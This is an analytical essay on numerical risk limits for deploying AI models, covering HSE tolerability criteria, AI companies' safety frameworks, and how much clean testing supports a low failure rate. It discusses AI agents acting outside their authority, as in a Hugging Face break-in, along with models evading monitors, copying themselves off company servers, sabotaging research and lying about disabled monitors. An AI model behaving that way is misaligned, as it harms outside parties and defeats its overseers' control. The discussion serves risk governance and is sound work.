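The people who would suffer most from a severe failure may never have heard of the deployment. An AI company's employees know roughly what they are working with, and their pay partly compensates them for the risk. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no say in whether OpenAI ran its agents.

HSE's tenfold stricter limit for the public reflects this difference, since it applies to people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE bases its upper limits on the principle of equity that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Benefits to others do not normally justify exceeding those limits. On that principle, a company could not defend a one percent chance of mass deaths by pointing to the medicines its model might help discover.

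A defender of one percent might answer using the same framework. HSE holds that people will tolerate some risk from, say, a power station in return for electricity, if the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. It does not require each person's consent. One percent could work as a similar ceiling, with a duty to keep reducing the risk below it. That doesn't seem obviously unfair for a billion-dollar failure with no deaths.

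But HSE is a public body, and its criterion for large accidents is based on a judgement by ministers. If an AI company sets its own limit, it gets much of the benefit of a lenient limit, while outsiders bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set such limits, and that companies should set them only if regulators don't.

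A developer might also argue that the public would face the danger anyway, because a competitor is about to deploy something similar. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies reason this way, every one of them could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### The cost of going lower

A stricter limit takes more money and time to meet. To get an honest estimate down from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a company may need closer monitoring, narrower permissions, more tests and more people to check the model's work. At some point it may not have the money or time to gather the evidence. Meanwhile its staff lack a model that could help them find security holes or study misalignment, and a less careful competitor may go ahead without waiting.

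Under HSE's rule for chemical sites, an operator whose risk is in the tolerable range must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The same rule could determine how much an AI company must spend on a safeguard. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested upper value of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the annual chance of a $1 billion failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It would save an average of $9 million a year, so at a ratio of 10 the company would have to spend up to $90 million a year on it. If the failure would cost $100 billion, the average saving would be $900 million a year and the spending limit would be $9 billion a year.

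Objections based on cost can therefore be reasonable for the smaller failure but weak for the larger one. They fail above the intolerable limit, where HSE expects action almost regardless of cost. These calculations also make the trade-off look more precise than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to measure.

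A company that lacks the resources to show that unrestricted use is safe can restrict the use. If a model has no internet access and can't launch training runs, the company must rule out far fewer ways the model could cause harm, and the delay affects only the riskiest work. This answers most of the objection well, but not the part about competitors, because one company's restraint doesn't slow the others. That is another reason to prefer a limit set by a regulator.

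Critics who call one percent too lax and critics who call it too strict are largely talking about different events. A company could address much of both complaints by keeping a one percent limit on the total yearly risk of billion-dollar failures that it could recover from, and setting a limit of 0.01 percent or less for failures a hundred times larger.

This method stops being useful for the largest death tolls. HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths averages one death per century. Allowing the same average for the death of all eight billion people would mean a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its criterion to apply to harms that large, and no company could produce evidence for such a figure. For anyone who thinks a model could cause human extinction, the limit would in practice ban the model.

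### Whether it is too early for numbers

Another objection is that nobody yet knows enough to set any number well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where assessors can concentrate on the limited set of accidents that would damage the core. The dangers from AI are broader and vaguer. To estimate the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, assessors would need to know which steps it helps with, whom it helps and by how much. He thinks rigorous answers may be out of reach until there are clearly dangerous systems to study, which there were not when he wrote, and that mature risk management could take decades.

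He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early rather than wait for it, then try them and revise them often, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

Some of his premises are out of date, but his doubt about rigorous estimates is still reasonable. The Hugging Face incident gave investigators a real case of models acting outside their authority, and Anthropic's monitor now counts blocked actions. But those records don't provide a failure rate for a model that nobody has used yet.

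Iteration works only if a company can recover from its mistakes. A product team can usually repair a faulty feature the week after releasing it, but a company whose model has copied itself to outside computers may not be able to get it back. Companies can safely learn from blocked actions and near misses, but much less safely from severe failures. Frequent revision also lets a company raise its limit just after a model has failed to meet it, which is the kind of reasoning Koessler and colleagues wanted to prevent.

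Even so, a provisional one percent limit could be one of the rough commitments Karnofsky recommends. The company could improve its estimation methods at any time, but could change the limit only before it had an estimate for the next model.

### Does a number claim too much?

A percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will exploit the uncertainty to reach the estimate they want, and that the figures will make it seem more plausible. These concerns don't necessarily mean that an honest company would give no number.

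Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw the opposite conclusion in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote in their own names for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They reviewed five developers' safety frameworks, published between 2023 and 2025, and complained that none specified how much remaining risk the company would accept or how to estimate it. They consider this omission overconfident, because covering only a list of dangers amounts to assuming that all the others are small enough to ignore.

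They would accept a guess, such as "We estimate a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated", because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for very different action from a 2 percent or 0.2 percent chance. They also want companies to estimate how reliable their safeguards are and how often their tests miss a danger, and to explain where each figure came from. They expect honest figures to show that the risk of continuing is unacceptable, though they themselves describe the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster only as "very high".

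They warn that when an opponent is searching for gaps, a defence that covers 99 percent of possible attacks may stop only 1 percent of attempts. If a model is trying to escape, a company that has blocked 99 of 100 routes can't conclude that the chance of escape is 1 percent.

The case against publishing guesses is still reasonable. A manager who sees an estimate of 0.8 percent against a limit of 1 percent may stop worrying, when a list of unanswered questions would have kept them worried. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps on the way to a harm, and bringing in outsiders, so that no one person can easily steer the total. This makes it harder to arrange a convenient answer, but it doesn't make the underlying guesses better.

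Collman and colleagues have the stronger argument, partly because the limit and the estimate are separate statements. A company can be as definite as it likes about its decision not to deploy above 1 percent, but it needs evidence to claim that a particular model is at 0.8 percent. If the company added that 0.5 percentage points of that estimate were a guess about routes to failure nobody had thought of, critics could at least dispute the guess.

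## What AI companies' written standards accept

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use. None appears to have set a maximum probability of severe harm, at one percent or any other level. Most express the limit in a phrase such as "acceptable levels", though xAI has used numerical test scores.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are undated. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and has a separate Preparedness Framework that sets out its own approach to the most serious risks.

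| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, if a model could pose significantly more risk than those already assessed | "In some cases", for risks from evading oversight | Yes, as one of five kinds of deployment |
| What starts a review? | Anthropic's own finding that an internal model poses such a risk | A planned deployment, or a material change in a model or its use | A planned deployment, plus regular assessments of internal use |
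| What risk is acceptable? | One that a "strong argument" shows to be contained, though Anthropic gives no guarantee | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" | Risk no higher than that of a "moderate or lower" model |

### What brings an internal model under review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models, but includes an internal model only if Anthropic decides it could pose significantly more risk, through misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. Any model that does "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is included automatically. Few models would qualify this way, because Anthropic had found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

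If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses such a risk, it has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish an analysis. The deadline doesn't depend on when staff start using the model, so they could use a new model for weeks before outsiders learn how Anthropic assessed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, does describe a review before internal deployment. The policy also requires each report to discuss whether decisions to deploy risky models internally since the last report still seem reasonable.

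OpenAI's framework is narrower. It covers models released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around the controls meant to oversee it. A cyberattack by an employee using a helpful-only model would seem to fall outside this wording, because the model would be obeying its user. OpenAI's policy statement of November 2026 has a separate heading for internal deployment, so the company's practice is probably broader than the framework.

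For models that EU law covers, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reason to think the risk may no longer be acceptable. One of its examples is a change in the model's "integrations into OpenAI's systems". Similarly, the one percent limit worded earlier requires a company to make a new estimate before it widens a model's permissions, but OpenAI doesn't promise to make its new assessment beforehand.

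Meta assesses the remaining risk before any deployment, including an internal one, but promises a public report only when it releases a model to outsiders. For internal use, it prepares a separate risk report and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate". The public might therefore never see the full assessment of a model that Meta uses only internally.

Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework, along with manipulation and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven outside experts grade the companies for the index. The panel found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

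Most of these triggers depend on someone at the company deciding that a model is dangerous enough to count. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, but the number has not made the decision much easier. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at twice the rate it would without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

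On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If no current model has crossed it, the November decision may not trigger that requirement yet, though METR has reviewed part of the August report anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened, so a review that starts when the company notices a change could start too late. Allowing the company to act on a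 forecast helps, but outsiders can't check a forecast that Anthropic has not published.

### How companies word the acceptable level

If a model could sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model will not cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself. The standard does not specify how strong the argument must be or how large an increase in the odds is substantial.

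The event in Anthropic's wording is also much more severe than most events a one percent limit might cover. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count. For an event that did count, one percent would be far too high a limit under the expected-loss calculation. A company could satisfy Anthropic's wording and still exceed a one percent limit on lesser failures, or stay within that limit and fail to satisfy the wording.

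Anthropic (2026) introduced its risk reports in February as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the August report states its main claims in words. It calls unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "very unlikely" means between 1 and 5 percent, and "somewhat likely" means between 60 and 80 percent. If a misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 0.2 and 2 percent. These ranges are invented, but they fit ordinary uses of the words, and they leave open whether the risk is above or below a one percent limit.

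Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer, though they set no percentage either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, notes that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The version in effect in May 2025 still promised prompt action to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready.

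In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a significant lead in developing a model that can automate research, or if its competitors can already show that their own such models are safe. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

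A one percent limit that applied whatever competitors did would therefore conflict with Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic's argument has some merit, since the total risk to the public does depend on every developer. But it means outsiders cannot be sure that Anthropic would stop at any given level of risk. The policy's main safeguard here is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risk from competitors.

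OpenAI defines the size of the harm more exactly. Its framework covers foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to at least about $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the framework, OpenAI currently estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but the document doesn't give the highest probability that OpenAI would accept. A one percent annual limit would be 50 times as high as HSE's criterion for an accident that kills 50 people, yet either figure would fit the phrase "acceptable levels".

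To reach its decision, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade several methods of detection. With a third-tier model, even monitoring its written reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The tiers describe what a model could do if it tried, so a company would still have to estimate how likely the model is to try and whether other safeguards would stop it.

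Two of OpenAI's rules would be useful alongside a numerical limit. First, OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a capability threshold when the company could not rule out that it had, even without direct evidence. Second, it records why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. An assessor with access to that record could check whether the conditions had changed.

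Meta defines its limit by comparison with lower-risk models. A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe may go ahead once safeguards bring its risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model, meaning one that "could not substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios Meta has identified. Taken literally, "could not" means a probability of zero, which no company could demonstrate. In practice the limit depends mostly on how "substantially" is interpreted, and Meta doesn't define it numerically.

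Meta's approach to loss of control is closer to Shlegeris's limit on escape. Meta aims to prevent the loss of its ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in operation, rather than trying to list every harm the model might cause. These losses are steps toward harm that a company can define and test for more easily than a catastrophe. Meta also places a model in its highest risk category if the model introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound". A company that applied this rule strictly could not use its ignorance of a risk as a reason to go ahead.

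These companies' standards include some numbers, but not a probability of catastrophe. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted risk report, and a model counts as a substitute for the company's researchers if it costs no more than five times as much. Those figures are much easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic explains the omission by saying that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. This is a fair reason not to claim a precise estimate, but a weaker reason for not saying how much risk would be too much.

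### xAI's numbers

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 did set numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as its belief.

It is unclear whether xAI still applies these limits. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026. Its reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to the company's deployment decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

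An outsider with access to the model and the test questions could check either limit, but neither score is a probability of severe harm. Suppose people with harmful aims send a model 1,000 restricted queries in a year, and it answers 1 in 20 of them, or 50. The chance of any severe harm that year is about 0.5 percent if 1 in 10,000 of those answers leads to it, and about 40 percent if 1 in 100 does. The test score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how many people ask, what they do with the answers or how much damage they cause.

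A limit on the share of queries answered is also weak against someone who keeps trying. If each reworded request had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time.

Another problem with the honesty score is that it counts all lies equally. A model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would pass, and it might be fairly safe in use if those lies were all trivial. A model that lied in only 1 percent of cases would score far better, but would be far more dangerous if it lied when someone asked whether it had disabled a monitor.

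The first limit hardly works inside a company, because helpful-only models would fail it immediately. xAI or any other developer would have to stop using such models or exempt them, and a developer that exempted them would need a different limit for the people and systems with access to them.

### What the reviewers criticised

The institute's panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. xAI got the lowest grade despite publishing explicit numbers, apparently because the panel wanted numbers connected to risk and to decisions. In its recommendations, the panel advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

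The panel told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". The institute had also sent companies a survey that included three questions on internal deployments. Of the five companies, only xAI did not respond.

The panel criticized pledges to pause most harshly. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to stop unilaterally as they approached dangerous levels of capability, and its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". For a one percent limit, this matters more than the missing percentage, because a numerical limit does little if a company relaxes it when a model is about to exceed it.

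These grades are averages of expert opinion, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's current policy took effect and before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's November statement may have made some of the criticism of the company out of date. The complaint about missing numbers still applies to Anthropic, because version 3.4 sets no maximum probability.

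According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of creating a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, Anthropic can change the commitments about internal models described above without any outside body's agreement. Its board must approve any change to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

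### Whether the bar should be lower inside the company

Companies have sometimes stopped a public release without announcing that they had also stopped internal use. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision concerned the public release, so it doesn't show what standard OpenAI applied to internal use.

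Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller internal research and development continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

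A company has good reasons to set a lower bar for internal use, because it knows its users, can watch what they do and can withdraw a model within hours. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a model for general access to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its safeguards, whereas internal use required a combination of access controls and monitoring. Meta expects catastrophes involving cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons to come more often from hostile outsiders than from internal use.

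Internal use can also make a company safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of AI-driven vulnerability searches across the industry. A company that kept a model from its own security staff until it was fit for public release would lose some of that benefit.

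But these reasons mostly concern misuse by outsiders and are much weaker for a model that acts outside its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault would be at least as dangerous on a company's research servers as in a customer's chat window, because an internal agent may have access to private code and the training of later models. Monitoring helps only if the model can't evade it. Meta considers loss of control about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind, and Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to apply most to systems AI companies use extensively themselves.

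Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to accepting this. Anthropic says it has now reached the level of automated research at which it thinks developers should show that even malicious insiders with the widest access could not use a model to do significantly more catastrophic harm. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and their controls would have to bind the chief executive too. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally.

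It seems most sensible to set the same limit on severe failure for internal and public deployment but let the required safeguards differ. The owner of a hacked server suffers the same loss whether the agent that hacked it was working for a customer or for its developer. A public chatbot needs strong defences against users who want help with weapons, but may need fewer against tampering with research it can't reach. The priorities are reversed for an internal agent that can edit training code, and the company should require better evidence about the model's inclinations before granting that access.

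A company can also restrict the riskiest internal use without stopping the rest. Anthropic is trying out a rule that applies for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it does not use the model in research to make the next one more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models with a large increase in capability.

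Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He proposes that developers assess alignment, monitoring and security before both internal deployment and release, and that regulators be able to block either. This would go further than his own company's policy, under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

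Using the same limit for internal work and public release means that the two stages share it. Under a one percent limit for the year, a company that had already accepted a 0.6 percent risk for its internal work would have 0.4 percent left for the public release. Giving each stage a separate one percent limit could almost double the total risk.

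## How many clean tests it takes to show a low failure rate

Before a company lets its staff use a new model, it can run the model on test tasks and count the severe failures. The count will probably be zero for any model the company would seriously consider using. But a clean run is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that fails on average once in 200 tasks has about a 61 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

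### The bound after a clean run

If a model fails in a share *p* of tasks and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95 percent confidence.

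The bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is easy to work out without a calculator. This approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

| Clean tests | Exact upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3 million | just under 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

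A company therefore needs 299 clean tests to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the number rises to 459.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that a model that passed has a failure rate that high also depends on how common such models are.

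If the model fails once, the company can still show a rate below 1 percent, but it needs more tests. The tester then has to find the rate at which the chance of *at most one* failure is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 473 tests with one failure and 628 with two. Planning for one failure from the start makes the test less likely to reject a good model. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing the 299-test version, which allows no failures. It has only about an 8 percent chance of failing the 473-test version.

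The company has to choose which version of the test to use before it starts. If it plans 299 tests, sees a failure and then extends the run to 473, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Retraining after a failure is worse, because the retrained model is a new model and its count restarts at zero. If a company tested ten models in turn, each with a 1 percent failure rate, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass 299 clean tests.

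These numbers all apply to the failure rate per session. A 1 percent limit on the chance of any failure in a whole year is much harder to test. For a year of ten million sessions, the rate per session must be no higher than about one in a billion, and by the shortcut, showing that takes 3 billion clean tests. The ratio is the same for any amount of use, so to show at 95 percent confidence that a year of work meets the limit, a company would need clean tests equal to about 300 years of that work.

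### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and repeating the same tasks breaks this assumption. Suppose a company runs 10 tasks 300 times each and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, the company has learned little more than it would from 10 runs, and the bound is closer to 26 percent than to 0.1 percent. Running many copies of the same model does not break the assumption, since the aim is to measure that model, flaws included.

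The tests also have to be a random sample of the work the model will actually do, with the same tools and permissions, and the model has to behave in the tests as it would in that work. Even a representative sample can include very little dangerous work. If only 3 of 299 clean sessions included permission to launch training runs, the upper bound on the failure rate for such sessions is 63 percent.

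Finally, these numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, 299 clean tests show a rate below 2 percent, and the company needs about twice as many to show a rate below 1 percent. If they notice one in ten, it needs about 3,000. For research sabotage, nobody knows what share reviewers would notice. Without a lower limit on that share, clean tests can't show that the failure rate is below any given level.

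### What a prior belief adds

A company whose limit is a credence can use Bayesian statistics to get one. The assessor starts with a prior, meaning a degree of belief in each possible failure rate, and then shifts belief away from the rates that the test results make unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this to a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the assessor began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance that the program gets through another *t* hours is:

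*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. For a 99 percent chance of no failures, the clean run has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead, so ten million sessions of use would need 990 million clean test sessions. That is about a third of the 3 billion above, because this calculation averages over the possible failure rates, while the confidence bound uses the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out.

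A more optimistic prior reduces the number further, but at some point the prior is doing all the work. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million. They describe the prior with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then:

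((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

With *a* at 0.11 and *b* at 837.2, the assessor gives the program an even chance of surviving a million hours after 1,000 hours of clean tests. But setting *t*₀ to zero shows that the same assessor already put that chance at 45.8 percent before any testing. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 332,333, the chance before testing was 49.9 percent, so the 1,000 hours of tests added a tenth of a percentage point.

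The same thing can happen with a model that may be misaligned. Suppose a developer thinks that its model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and that a model without the flaw never fails. The developer then runs 1,000 tests, and the model passes them all.

| How often a flawed model fails | Credence in a flaw after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 sessions | about 1 in 200,000 |
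| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 9.1% |
| 1 in a million sessions | 9.99% |

In every row, a flawed model would almost certainly fail at some point in ten million sessions, so the second column is also the chance of a severe failure over that much use. The tests are strong evidence against a flaw that causes frequent failures but almost no evidence against one that causes rare failures. In the last row, the developer's estimate is the same after testing as before. If the developer had started at 0.5 percent instead of 10, it would have met a 1 percent limit without learning anything from the tests.

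Priors can still be legitimate, but they need their own evidence, such as the record of earlier models built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose 20 previous models were all trouble-free could therefore claim about a 95 percent chance that the next one will be too, and would need 98 such models to claim 99 percent. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when the developer built it to be more capable.

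### What software engineers concluded

Engineers who wanted computers to control aircraft faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait on average more than a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

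Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment that had tracked six programs as their bugs were removed. One program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

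Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A developer that retrains its model on the failures its tests reveal should probably expect something similar, with the common failures disappearing early and the rare ones remaining. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program again for a long time.

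Adding a monitor or a second program does not remove the need for many tests. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the two fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot establish independence at very low rates. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a tester would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing and might take this as proof of independence. Testing can reveal frequent joint failures, but ruling out rare ones takes as many tests as measuring the whole system directly.

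Regulators responded by not requiring developers to demonstrate such a low failure rate for software. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour excludes software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini, and the industry's guidance on aircraft software prescribed good development practice because nobody could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines of the time instead barred safety cases from assuming that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 clean tests can support that figure, and the plant's other safety systems have to provide any further reduction in risk.

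*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits such as one in 10,000. They had meant that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

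AI companies can now run enough tests to show much lower failure rates than was once practical. If a test session took an hour, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at one time could complete 3 million sessions in 100 hours, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in a million. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion sessions and more than 11 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that as computing gets cheaper, the doubt shifts to whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. With 3 million transcripts to check, an AI company would have to rely on other AI systems for most of the marking.

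### Forecasting from the worst queries

A pass or fail result is a crude summary of a test because a model's output is partly random. A query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both passed may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and this difference helps predict what will happen with more queries.

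Their method estimates the elicitation probability of each of a few hundred test queries. If the bad output is a specific sentence, the developer can calculate this directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise, the developer has to sample many answers to the same query. The developer then takes the ten highest probabilities and converts each, *p*, to a score, −log(−log *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The developer fits that line to the ten scores and extends it to the number of queries it expects in use.

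Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

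Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimating the risk is the worse error for a safety estimate, and the method did so in 34 percent of cases, against 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

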